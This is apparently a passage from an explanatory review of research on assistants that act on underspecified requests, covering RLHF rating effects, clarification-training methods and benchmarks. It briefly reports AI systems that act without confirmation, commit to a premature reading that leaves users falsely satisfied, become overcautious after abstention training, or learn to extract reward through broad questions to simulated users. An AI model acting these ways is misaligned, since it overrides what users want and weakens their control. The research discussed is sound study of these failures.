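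Good learners were sometimes harder to help than poor ones. One simple strategy, staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss, works poorly alone, but it lets the robot infer from each choice whether the last round paid off. With the robot's help, this learner fell only 3.5 payoffs short of always playing the best machine, close to the best unaided strategy, which fell 3.2 short. Similarly, a user who simply accepts or rejects every draft may be easier to help than one who thinks harder but gives less feedback.

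These learners were all computer programs. The robots could also do harm when their model of the human's learning strategy was wrong, and it isn't clear which strategies real people use. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the model to people who avoid risk, but let the robot see the payoffs. In Chan's model, each machine's odds are fixed from the start and nothing the robot shows the human can change what she likes, so she discovers a preference that already existed, as Plott would expect.

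### Questions that shape the answer

If people form preferences while they answer, the order and wording of the questions affect the result. Order can mislead even someone who knows what she wants. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, imagine a student who wants a cheap, unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university. Her best option is a studio five minutes away for 600 Swiss francs.

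The search tool's first question is whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind which, but answers "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool may then recommend an apartment 14 minutes away at the same rent, or one seven minutes away for 800 francs. Her answer was a *means objective*, something she wants only because she expects it to bring her something else. If the tool had let her start with furniture, she could have said that she wanted an unfurnished place.

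In the flat-hunting experiment, order may also have affected how much people were willing to pay. Students who started without suggestions chose flats costing 587 francs on average, then 613 francs with suggestions. Those who started with suggestions chose flats costing 527 francs on average, then 477 francs without them. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings believe that the first group failed to find a good flat, accepted a high price and then became willing to pay even more. But the groups may have differed from the start, and the second group's fall in price could have been chance.

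Wording can have similar effects. Asking "How personal should the statement be?" suggests to the applicant that it should be at least somewhat personal. Asking "Would you rather write about your work or your family?" makes her choose between subjects she could have combined. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers changed their preferences when asked to price bets instead of choosing between them, so even two fair questions may get conflicting answers.

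Viappiani and colleagues recommend letting people state preferences about any feature, in any order, and change or withdraw them later. They recommend asking about realistic options instead of abstract features, and they reject fixed sequences of questions. An assistant built on a language model doesn't need a fixed sequence. It can ask a question, accept "I don't mind" as an answer, and follow up on something the user raises instead. It can also ask a user why she wants an apartment, which could reveal that furniture matters to her.

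A designer can check whether an answer is stable by having the assistant ask again in a different way. The assistant might show the applicant the same two openings later in reverse order, or ask what she would gain by including the clinic and then what she would lose by leaving it out. If her answers conflict, the assistant should treat the matter as undecided. She has to answer an extra question each time, so the check makes sense for the theme of the statement but not for the font.

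Recording where each preference came from also helps. Ram and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed almost never separated tentative preferences from firm commitments, and rarely recorded what the user and the system had each contributed. An assistant could record "500 words" as something the applicant stated herself and "research" as something she picked from three themes it had offered. After she has read a draft, it could use this record to decide which of the two to ask about again.

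None of this makes the questions neutral for someone who hasn't yet formed a preference. If a designer shuffles the three themes for each user, no theme gains an advantage overall, but each user still sees one of them first.

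## What training on rated answers rewards

Language models can ask useful questions when researchers tell them to, as GPT-4 did for Li and colleagues. Whether an assistant asks without being told depends largely on its training. In the usual method, people write sample answers and compare single replies without seeing what would have happened after the assistant asked a question.

### How InstructGPT learned from requests

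Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe what about 40 contractors, called labellers, contributed to InstructGPT's instruction tuning (step 1) and RLHF (steps 2 and 3):

1. Labellers wrote good answers to one set of requests for GPT-3 to imitate.
2. They ranked between four and nine replies to each request in a second set, and the reward model learned from the rankings.
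3. The model answered further requests and learned to get higher scores from the reward model.

Incomplete requests cause problems at each step of training. A labeller answering the applicant's one-line request would have had to invent her life story or reply with a question. OpenAI told labellers to try to infer what the user wanted, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. The model therefore learned from people's guesses, and labellers probably skipped the requests that most obviously called for a question. Labellers also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 requests in this set, leaving few from real customers.

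In the second step, 26,584 of the 33,207 requests came from customers, so labellers were usually judging replies to strangers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misread a user's intention. They wanted the model to respect "implicit intentions" as well as explicit ones, but their examples of implicit intentions are staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm, which are different in kind from the applicant's word limit.

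Under the instructions for the final evaluation, labellers could count a clarifying question as helpful when a request was "too confusing". But an underspecified request often isn't confusing. "Write a draft of my personal statement" is easy to understand, and the difficulty appears only when someone tries to write it.

In the third step, each training episode ended after one reply. If the reply contained a question, the model never received an answer, so it could not earn a reward for the better result that the answer would have made possible.

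The method worked as OpenAI intended. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but they were judging one reply at a time.

### The dinner request as a rater sees it

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman who wanted help planning her father's birthday dinner. One is a complete plan for a quiet restaurant meal, with a booking time and a suggested toast. The other asks, "Would he prefer a quiet meal out or a party at home?"

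With the values from the earlier calculation, the plan is worth 0.68 on average and asking first is worth 0.9. But the rater sees only the next reply. The question contains no plan, and its only visible effect is the 0.1 deducted for making the daughter answer. To prefer the question, the rater has to imagine that she answers and that the assistant then uses her answer well. A rater who would have chosen a restaurant anyway may not notice that the plan is a guess.

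Herlihy and colleagues make the same argument, and suggest that raters may find even a wrong or long-winded answer more helpful than a question. They describe a third option, *hedging*, in which the assistant covers every case in one long reply. A rater may think this thorough, but the daughter has to read about restaurants, parties and barbecues to find the part she needs. In their tests, GPT-4, since superseded, mostly answered directly or hedged. They conjecture that this is linked to how answers are rated.

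Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into a strong habit. A reward model like InstructGPT's gives each reply a score r and learns scores that fit

P(raters prefer the plan) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_plan − r_question))

If four raters in five prefer the plan, the difference between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. The developers then train the assistant to get high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from what it learned from the demonstrations. If these were the only two possible replies, the best policy under that rule would be

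odds of giving the plan = odds before this training × e^((r_plan − r_question)/β)

Suppose the assistant asked the question 30% of the time before training. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds that it gives the plan by 4, so it asks about 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by 16, so it asks less than 3% of the time, even though one rater in five preferred the question.

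### How preference training affected checking

If this argument is right, models should check their understanding less after preference training. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect using conversations between people about emotional support, language teaching and charitable giving. They gave a model the conversation leading up to each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had it write that message instead. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

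GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such an act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never asked one.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it repeatedly during training. Training on demonstrations made no clear difference to how well the model's grounding acts matched the places where people used them. Preference training made the match worse for all three kinds of act, though only follow-up questions became rarer, falling from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages. Acknowledgements rose, and clarifying questions went from 0.47% to 0.93%, a difference that could be due to chance.

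In a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on human ratings, grounding acts did become less frequent, falling by an average of 7.0% after one method of preference training and 12.1% after another. This supports the argument, but the declines are modest. Mistral was already asking far fewer clarifying questions than people before its preference training began, so ratings can't be the only cause. Questions were also rare in the demonstrations, where the assistant asked one in only about 12% of the sample conversations.

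Shaikh and colleagues also examined the comparisons they had used to train Mistral. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. However, a language model gave the ratings, and the count includes every kind of question, even an offer to continue. The difference shows that this training discouraged questions, but it is weaker evidence of what human raters like.

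### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried to correct the problem by judging a reply on how the conversation turned out. They used short factual questions that people had answered differently, for instance because "football" can mean two sports. For each answer, they simulated a user who meant the question that way.

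For every factual question, a model proposed six clarifying questions. The simulated users replied to each one, and a second model used their replies to give final answers. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. Direct answers were scored the same way and won ties, which discouraged needless questions. If ten people sent the dinner request and six wanted a restaurant, the restaurant plan would score 0.6, while a question that let the assistant satisfy everyone would score 1.

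The researchers trained three small models on these scores. For comparison, they also trained models on the same clarifying questions ranked by an existing reward model, which was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers that a system gave with the share of its answers that were expected.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
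|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the final answers they led to raised scores by between 4.4 and 5.6 points over the single-reply rankings. Training on the single-reply rankings left Llama 3 slightly worse than no preference training. A reward model trained on single replies is evidently poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones.

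That comparison concerns which question to ask. The systems in the last row also had to decide whether to ask one, and they asked 56% to 61% of the time. The Llama 2 version was better than chance at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%). But its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

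Clarifying questions may also look more useful here than they would be with real people. GPT-4 played the users in the final test and was given the answer each one expected. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, where there should have been little to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general, but hints might explain some of the gain.

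### The case for answering first

Raters who prefer a full answer may be right about what most users want. In the dinner example, an assistant does better by acting if it is more than 87.5% sure that it understands the request correctly, and it can be surer than that for many everyday requests.

People playing the assistant rarely ask for clarification either. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants asked for it in 2% of their turns in real chat logs, the same rate as people playing the assistant in a separate collection of conversations. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones. The human assistants may have understood better, or had easier tasks.

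The same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, asked an appropriate question in response to only 2.2% of the requests that supposedly needed one. One of those requests was "What causes tailbone pain?" Many people would rather get a list of causes than a clarifying question. The benchmark relies on a model's predictions of how users would continue the conversation, so it doesn't show that users wanted to be asked.

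A good first answer can also help users work out what they want, as Brooks's prototypes were meant to do. The daughter may see the restaurant plan and realise at once that her father would hate it. This argument is strongest when a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of reading, and weaker when an agent has already paid the restaurant's deposit.

Jo and colleagues object that a polished result can settle decisions users haven't yet made and make alternatives harder to consider. Ratings of single replies can't show who is right, because they leave out what happens next. A plan that prompts a useful correction from the daughter can get the same rating as one she accepts and later regrets.

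### Whether current assistants ask at the right time

Developers now disclose little about the instructions they give raters, but some changes in how answers are rated are public. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that language models increasingly replace human raters in both training and evaluation. These models may inherit biases from the ratings they were trained on, possibly including a preference for complete answers.

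Training with checkable rewards lets developers set the balance between answering and declining more directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. When the researchers removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much more cautious and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell sharply.

Some AI products now ask users questions before starting a task. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the documentation for two examples, OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's software for building agents. Jo and colleagues argue that training still tends to reward single replies, and that newer methods that consider later turns in the conversation still assume the user has a fixed goal. The simulated users in Zhang, Knox and Choi's work had fixed goals.

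Recent agents often ask users few questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the tasks that involved finding information and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, but none of the other seven models did so in more than 5%. Average task completion fell from 69% to 44% when simulated users put requests in their own words. But requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong.

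How much missing information helps also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information at different points in 84 of Pu's shortened tasks. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. That rate fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, about the same as when they never learned it. Information about which inputs to use stayed useful until roughly halfway through the work.

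The researchers then gave three models, all since superseded, another group of incomplete tasks and let them decide whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so asking in half the sessions isn't obviously too much, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". The first questions probably did come too late, at least when the goal was unclear.

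More capable models aren't necessarily better at judging when to ask and when to answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) rewards models for reaching the user's meaning without wasted questions. On one of its main measures, the older GPT-4.1 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simple changes to the prompt changed how often models asked instead of answering.

The best evidence on how people respond to being asked what they want comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as a group dinner. Everyone sent the assistant prewritten requests. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each reply, and the assistant followed their answers. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a smart lock would arrive after the deadline for installing it.

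| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% thought the questions took extra effort, although the researchers had picked good ones and were paying the participants. The questions also reduced the number of people who wanted changes to suit their tastes. But people who had answered them checked the replies less carefully. They accepted 60% of flawed replies when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

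Letting raters take part in the whole conversation would therefore not fully solve the problem. A rater who has just answered two sensible questions about a dinner may give the plan high marks even if it goes over budget. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoided this by checking each result against the known answer to a factual question, but a plan for a father's birthday dinner has no known answer to check against.

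## Experiments in training assistants to ask

To train an assistant to ask about tasks like this, researchers have to specify the user's goal themselves. They assign the goal to a simulated user, let the assistant talk to it, and reward the assistant when the result fits the goal. The questions the assistant learns to ask depend partly on how much of the goal the simulated user has access to.

### Users who know their goal but leave parts out

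*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on conversations between two copies of GPT-4. One copy played a user with a vague request, such as finding the best yoga class in "my city". The other asked about the missing details and offered possible answers with each question. The trained model correctly judged whether a task was vague more than 85% of the time, but calling every task vague would have scored 88%, because 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague. It also recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, which is a more impressive result.

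A model trained this way learns the kinds of questions GPT-4 would have asked, whether or not they help. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) instead rewarded questions for their effect on the answer. GPT-4 wrote an ideal answer to an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, using a description of the person asking. A second model played that person, and Mistral 7B, which did not see the description, asked it up to three questions. For each pairing of a person and a request, the researchers ran ten conversations and kept the one after which the original Mistral was most likely to produce the ideal answer. They trained Mistral on these conversations and repeated the process.

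After two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Adding the model's own answers to the training data fixed this. When the researchers used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model learned to make up facts about users, because those answers contained details that no question had revealed.

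The ideal answers are also the weakest part of the method. In one, GPT-4 advises an astrophysicist called Zara about a job interview. Her description says that she likes sailing and has been getting letters from a stranger, and the answer mentions both, telling her to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A real applicant would probably find this odd. The method rewards questions that make such answers more likely, so it can reward asking about hobbies that have nothing to do with the task. Andukuri and colleagues did not test the model with real users.

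Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating what would happen next:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement rating)

Task success measures how closely the final result matches a reference, such as a published article. The length penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write, up to 1. Another model rates how engaging the conversation is on a scale from 0 to 1. In the dinner example, the assistant's question would get credit for the better plan that followed it.

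The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and maths. One version of the training raised the share of its code that passed the tests from 9.3% to 13.0%, and its accuracy in maths from 11.0% to 16.5%. Its engagement rating in the writing task rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, which is less surprising because the training directly rewarded such ratings. The model also asked for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. In a separate test, it asked about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

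Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model. People using it spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

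The trained assistant's questions may have helped some participants form goals as well as state them. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study can't show how many people would rather have taken a quick draft and left.

### Recovering deleted details

With both methods, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning what the user had left out. M R and colleagues can measure this directly because they delete the information themselves. They split each image description into at least 20 details and hid between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important details more often. One resulting request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the horse and buggy on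 the sign and the blue sky behind it.

The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks the simulated user questions and then writes a full description. During training it could ask one question for each missing detail, but it didn't know how many there were. Another model checks which hidden details appear in the description, and the reward is

reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details in total

An assistant that recovers six of the eight details about the sign gets 0.75. The researchers had the assistant try each request 32 times and adjusted it to favour the attempts that beat the average for that request. If the average was 0.5, a score of 0.75 would count as 0.25 above it. This comparison reduces the credit for easy guesses. Many attempts might put a blue sky behind the sign without asking, so guessing one would earn little advantage. An attempt that uncovered a horse and buggy by asking could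 gain more, because few attempts would include one without asking.

Over a whole conversation, this reward approximates the total value of information in the formula the researchers started from. They trained one version of the assistant with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and another with impatient ones, who could stop at any point. The table shows how much of the hidden detail each version recovered for 78 new images.

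| | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, all answered | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so it had not simply made the assistant better at guessing. Being able to ask questions improved the untrained assistant's results by 13 percentage points and those of the assistant trained with patient users by 65.

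Training the assistant with impatient users gave no clear advantage, although it might have been expected to teach the assistant to ask its most useful questions first. When the test users were impatient, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

M R and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had learned to exploit the simulated user, which was told to give one detail at a time and only when asked. With the assistant trained on patient users, 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed two or more hidden details. The simulated user rarely volunteered anything off topic, but for 81% of the details it revealed, the assistant had asked only about the general topic. For example, the assistant might ask what was in the background, and the simulated user would list everything there. The researchers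 reasonably conclude that the assistant earned most of its reward by asking. Still, it seems to have learned that broad questions work, which is true of a user who has the complete answer in front of them.

The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. Both trained versions usually asked fewer questions when they could choose how many to ask than when they had one per hidden detail, and they recovered an average of 7 to 13 percentage points less. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards an assistant for deciding when to ask as well as what to ask, and reports more completed tasks in shorter conversations. But training can also lead an assistant to act too soon. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents with simulated users who describe their needs incompletely, and reports that the trained agents sometimes acted without confirmation.

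### The trained assistant with real people

M R and colleagues then had 76 people try the version trained with patient users. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image that would match it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any time. An image generator produced a picture only after the questions ended. Everyone did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order, and could earn a bonus for close matches.

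| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first prompt. The trained assistant nearly doubled the gain in similarity, but both gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Another model measured the similarity and participants did not rate the images, so it isn't clear how much of the difference a person would notice.

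Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but each exchange was longer. After statistical adjustment, its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and participants' answers were about 17 words longer. The untrained assistant more often asked narrow questions such as "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one asked what the background or foreground should include. Participants replied to the trained assistant in fuller sentences and hedged less.

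They may have stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, as M R and colleagues suggest, or because longer questions took more effort to answer. The simulation could not have shown this, since the simulated users' patience did not depend on how useful the questions were. Researchers are trying to build more realistic simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026), for instance, trains them partly on private notes, collected by Jin and colleagues, in which people explained why they sent each message.

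The experiment is good evidence that training can help assistants recover unstated goals. The participants' first prompts had a median length of 74 words, much longer than the applicant's request, yet they left out details that the participants could see on the screen. The participants could also look at the photograph again whenever the assistant asked about it. The applicant has no finished statement to look at, so if an assistant asks her what the opening should include, she has to decide. She may find a long, broad question harder to answer than a choice between two openings. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to preferences that are uncertain or still changing.

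### Users who discover their goal along the way

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for users who can't yet answer such questions. Their simulated user works down its tree of preferences from vague to specific. If I(t) is the set of preferences it can state at turn t, the set after the assistant's next reply is

I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {next preferences that the reply asks about or satisfies}

In the personal essay example, "a unique tone" leads to "personal but composed", which leads to "personally revealing but emotionally restrained". A personal but composed draft would therefore let the user ask for that tone, and could then lead them to the third preference.

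A reply that comes close can also help the user discover a preference. If the user would like a cat and the assistant offers a dog, that reply adds 0.25 towards a threshold that the researchers set at random between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.6, three such near misses would move the preference from undiscovered to "emerging", when the user can only hint at it. More near misses would then move it to discovered.

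To build these preferences, the researchers took existing stories, articles and drawings, had a model list what was distinctive about each, and made the list gradually vaguer. A typical example had about 27 preferences. The simulated user starts with a few of the vaguest, and the assistant's reward for each reply is

reward = preferences newly discovered − length penalty

In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each *token* (a word or part of a word) beyond the first 250, up to a maximum of 1. A 650-token reply that uncovered two preferences would score 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The researchers had two larger models reply to the simulated user at each turn and trained small models on the higher-scoring replies. They then trained the small models to prefer those replies to the lower-scoring ones.

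The first of these steps alone made the models offer options or ask questions too often. A user who has chosen a direction may need to see it developed before discovering more specific preferences. The best version of Qwen3-8B mixed the two approaches. In one conversation, a simulated user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the company's chief executive, but was unsure about the setting and technology. The untrained model kept revising the same draft, while the trained one offered three different directions, and the user discovered that they preferred a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology.

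Kim and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, so we can compare training for the two kinds of user. The table shows three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns give the percentage of preferences uncovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. The last column shows how closely the assistant's text matches a finished article, which the simulated user has as its goal from the start, as in Wu's experiments.

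| Version | Stories | Articles | Drawings | Match with a fixed article (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% | 0.239 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 0.214 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 0.274 |

CollabLLM uncovered fewer preferences than the untrained model in all three tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that it mainly asks clarifying questions, which these users often can't answer. More surprisingly, it also did worse than the untrained model when users had a fixed goal. It had done better in Wu's tests, so that result may depend on the set-up. DiscoverLLM did best when users had a fixed goal, which suggests that an assistant trained for undecided users can still help decided ones.

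Training improved the finished work less than it improved the discovery of preferences. In the story task, the most heavily trained version of Qwen3-8B uncovered 45.2% of preferences, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model with a helpful prompt. Its final stories satisfied only 33.7% of the most specific preferences, compared with 30.8% for the prompted untrained model. Five turns may be too few to discover so many preferences and act on them all.

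### Whether the options found a preference or formed it

In the study with real people, 75 participants wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with an untrained Qwen3-8B, a prompted Qwen3-8B or DiscoverLLM. On average, people were more satisfied with DiscoverLLM and spent less time. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person.

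Some participants said that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood preferences people already had. But someone who formed a preference only after reading an attractive option might say the same thing. Others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that the assistant had deleted an idea when asked only to adjust it.

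Their model assumes that users never abandon a preference once they have discovered it. To check this, the researchers had a language model flag possible reversals in the 75 conversations, then read the flagged ones. They confirmed reversals in only four, including a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". The language model may have missed others. The participants were also writing for a short paid study, so they had less reason to reconsider than the applicant would have after showing her draft to a tutor.

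Even if people rarely reversed their preferences, that would not show they had them beforehand, since people may also stick with a preference they have just formed. A better test would show different sets of options to people who start with the same request and check whether they end up wanting similar things. Kim and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Premature answers and generic questions

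Jo and colleagues object that training for whole conversations still assumes a fixed goal. To support this, they tried CollabLLM and STaR-GATE on 11 requests about writing, education and advice, including maths and coding problems from students. They sent each request once on its own and once with background about the user. CollabLLM often gave complete answers too early, while STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions even when it could have helped immediately.

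In one case, a child learning to program wants to add the numbers from 1 to 10, but the program prints 9. CollabLLM pointed out that the code printed the wrong variable and supplied a corrected version. Jo and colleagues would have preferred it to find out what the child had misunderstood. They also note that it didn't explain the second mistake, which is that the loop stops at 9. STaR-GATE offered no correction and asked which parts of the code the child found most confusing. When a doctoral student asked how to stop putting off maths homework, STaR-GATE asked about favourite hobbies, as one would expect from a model trained towards answers like the one GPT-4 wrote for Zara.

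Extra background did not reliably help. When Jo and colleagues added that the doctoral student was depressed and very busy, CollabLLM went from asking what was causing the trouble to listing productivity techniques. It may have treated the background as enough to act on, although the reason the student kept stopping was still unknown.

This was a qualitative check in which Jo and colleagues wrote the requests, decided what an ideal assistant would do and judged the replies themselves. They did not compare the trained models with untrained ones, so the cases can't show that training caused the problems. Some replies were good. CollabLLM asked sensible questions about a children's book proposal, and Jo and colleagues approved of STaR-GATE's question to a student who found the formal definition of a limit confusing. They mostly judged opening replies, whereas Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM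 to do well over several turns. For example, a child who gets working code in the first reply may go on to ask why it works.

In one case, the user has a mistaken belief about the task. A student asks for help designing an API, a way for programs to exchange data, because online tutorials mentioned APIs. The teacher only wanted a program to organise homework. CollabLLM suggested dropping the API because the teacher hadn't asked for one. The reply listed for the version of the prompt without background also mentions the teacher, although that prompt did not, so the researchers may have mixed up the outputs. The training could not have taught CollabLLM to look for such mistakes, because none of its simulated users had goals that rested on a false belief. Neither did those in STaR-GATE, DiscoverLLM or the image experiment.

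## Who should settle what the user left open

Developers can train an assistant to ask more questions, look harder for missing facts or guess more boldly, but they first have to decide which it should do. Some researchers would rather teach users to write better instructions. Others want the assistant to work out what the task needs, or to help users decide what they want. Much of the AI industry competes on answering quickly.

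### Teaching users to specify

The best case for teaching users comes from Ma's trial, in which 40 minutes of practice writing requirements improved people's prompts far more than a standard video did. A user who can specify what she wants makes the decisions herself. Writing requirements may also lead her to make decisions she had overlooked, such as what should happen when a game of Connect 4 ends in a tie.

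Jo and colleagues consider such training a useful remedy but think the problem starts earlier. Before a user can say what kind of help she wants, she has to think about her goals and doubts. This is hard work, and AI products make it easy to skip. An empty text box encourages a one-line request, and a subscriber pays nothing extra to try again. People also tend to prefer quick action with immediate results to slower planning, which economists call *present bias*. The applicant may know how to write a good brief and still type one line because she wants to finish.

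Training can't give users facts they don't have, and Ma's participants had a finished application in front of them to describe. Training probably helps people most when they often give an assistant the same sort of work, like the manager with her Monday report.

### Working out what the task needs

Liu and colleagues want the assistant to treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires. They use the term *outcome alignment* for the ability to meet a task's true requirements while the user still understands only some of them.

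This approach is most convincing for users like the checkout owner, who can't supply the missing facts. It would also spare other users from spelling out what the project files already show.

Current agents are not good at this, as their low scores on TiGanEval showed. They do better when a missing requirement makes something break. On their first delivery, the eight leading models earned 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. A program that charges a customer twice may reveal the fault when the agent runs it, but a study with the wrong control group runs without error, so the agent has to learn about the requirement by reading.

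The benchmark leaves out harder cases, in which two behaviours would both work and the owner ought to choose between them. Human reviewers repaired any task in which the project's evidence did not point to a single required behaviour, as a test with right answers requires. An agent could therefore score perfectly and still be bad at recognising when someone else should make a decision.

### Helping the goal take shape

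Jo and colleagues take their title from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep. The broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. In a *Fantasia interaction*, an assistant commits to one reading of a request that may have been only an early sign of what the user wanted.

They describe three ways this goes wrong. The first is *premature execution*, when the assistant does the work before the user has formed a goal. The applicant saves some planning, but then finds that the draft isn't what she wants and spends the evening correcting it.

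*False satisfaction* is harder to detect. Someone who is burnt out asks for productivity advice, gets a sensible list and feels better for a day, but then the problem returns. Since the user leaves happy, neither a rating nor a chat log would show that anything was wrong.

In *anchoring*, an early result becomes the reference point for everything after it. The applicant edits the draft's sentences but keeps its structure, tone and themes, and never considers a very different story about herself.

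To avoid these failures, Jo and colleagues propose that the assistant choose among four actions at each turn:

- widen the user's idea of what help is available, for example by offering to interview the applicant about her work instead of writing a draft;
- ask for missing information, such as the word limit;
- help her form a goal, perhaps by asking which days at the clinic she still thinks about;
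- produce the work, once the goal is clear enough.

They write the choice as a *routing policy*, π(aₜ | x₁:ₜ), which gives the probability of taking action a at turn t given everything the assistant has seen so far. Developers would train it on an outcome measured later, such as how the finished statement turned out. After picking an action, the assistant still has to choose the specific question or suggestion. A more specialised version would first identify the type of task and its usual stages, then estimate which stage the user had reached. For creative writing, the stages might be finding ideas, arranging them and refining the text.

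Every question puts some burden on the user, so the policy has to balance that burden against the harm from a mistake, as in the birthday-dinner calculation.

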